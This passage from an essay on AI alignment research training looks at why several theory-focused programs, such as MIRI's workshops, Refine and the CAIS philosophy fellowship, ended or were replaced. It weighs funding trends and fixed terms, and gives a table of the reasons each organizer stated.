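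The clearest comment from a funder of theoretical training came from Ryan Kidd, who thought large funders had been moving away from basic research. The funders MATS interviewed in 2024 also preferred that independent researchers build on a few existing directions. This would make it hard to fund another program like Refine, which aimed to produce agendas that didn't build on existing ones.

The evidence from grants is more mixed. Open Philanthropy recommended large grants for both the Center for AI Safety's philosophers and the 2025 PIBBSS fellowship. Smaller efforts closer to agent foundations had more trouble. Kosoy couldn't get funding for her 2025 program, so it never ran. AFFINE, a support network with the same name as the 2026 seminar, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. Dovetail, though, got money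 from a British government agency for this kind of work. Funders may have preferred larger organizations with longer track records, or doubted particular people or plans, so these few cases don't show that they objected to theory itself.

### Programs with a fixed end

Some programs ended because they were only planned to run for a fixed period. The Center for AI Safety advertised its philosophy fellowship for January to August 2023, with a set number of places. The fellows wrote a lot, so a lack of achievement probably wasn't why the center didn't repeat the program.

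The residency that PIBBSS and Iliad scheduled for early 2026 also had fixed dates. The Iliad Fellowship replaced it and continued its central activity, mentored research by people with strong mathematical training, in longer rounds.

### Which endings say something about teaching?

The table gives each organizer's stated reason. Where the entry is "not stated", the explanations above are inferences from other events at the time.

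| Program | Last run | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops | July 2018 | not stated | MIRI |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | August 2019 | not stated | CFAR and MIRI |
| AIRCS | before the pandemic | the pandemic, then the end of the research it recruited for | *Apply*; CFAR staff |
| Refine | August to October 2022 | effort required, other programs, more valuable research | Conjecture |
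| CAIS philosophy fellowship | January to August 2023 | fixed term | Center for AI Safety |
| MIRIx | discontinued as of 2024 | not stated | MIRI |
| Research Residency | scheduled for January and February 2026 | became the Iliad Fellowship | Iliad |

Refine is the only program here whose organizer connected its end to what participants had achieved. Shimi concluded that reaching his target would take more work than he wanted to do, but he didn't conclude that it was impossible. The end of AIRCS is little evidence of how well it taught, because even a workshop that finds and prepares good recruits is of little use to an employer that has stopped recruiting.

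The end of MIRI's agent foundations team had to do with whether research can succeed in time. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right that it can't, training more theorists would be a poor use of resources even if the training worked perfectly. According to MIRI's January 2024 update, they also believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. This view bears more directly on teaching, because no course could remove a limit on cognitive ability. But it is a view about solving alignment, and someone who can't do that can still learn to find a flaw in a definition or turn a vague idea into a conjecture.

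A program's survival also isn't good evidence that it taught conceptual research well. MATS has grown partly because it trains experimenters employers want to hire, and it would have had that advantage over Refine even if both programs had taught conceptual research equally well.
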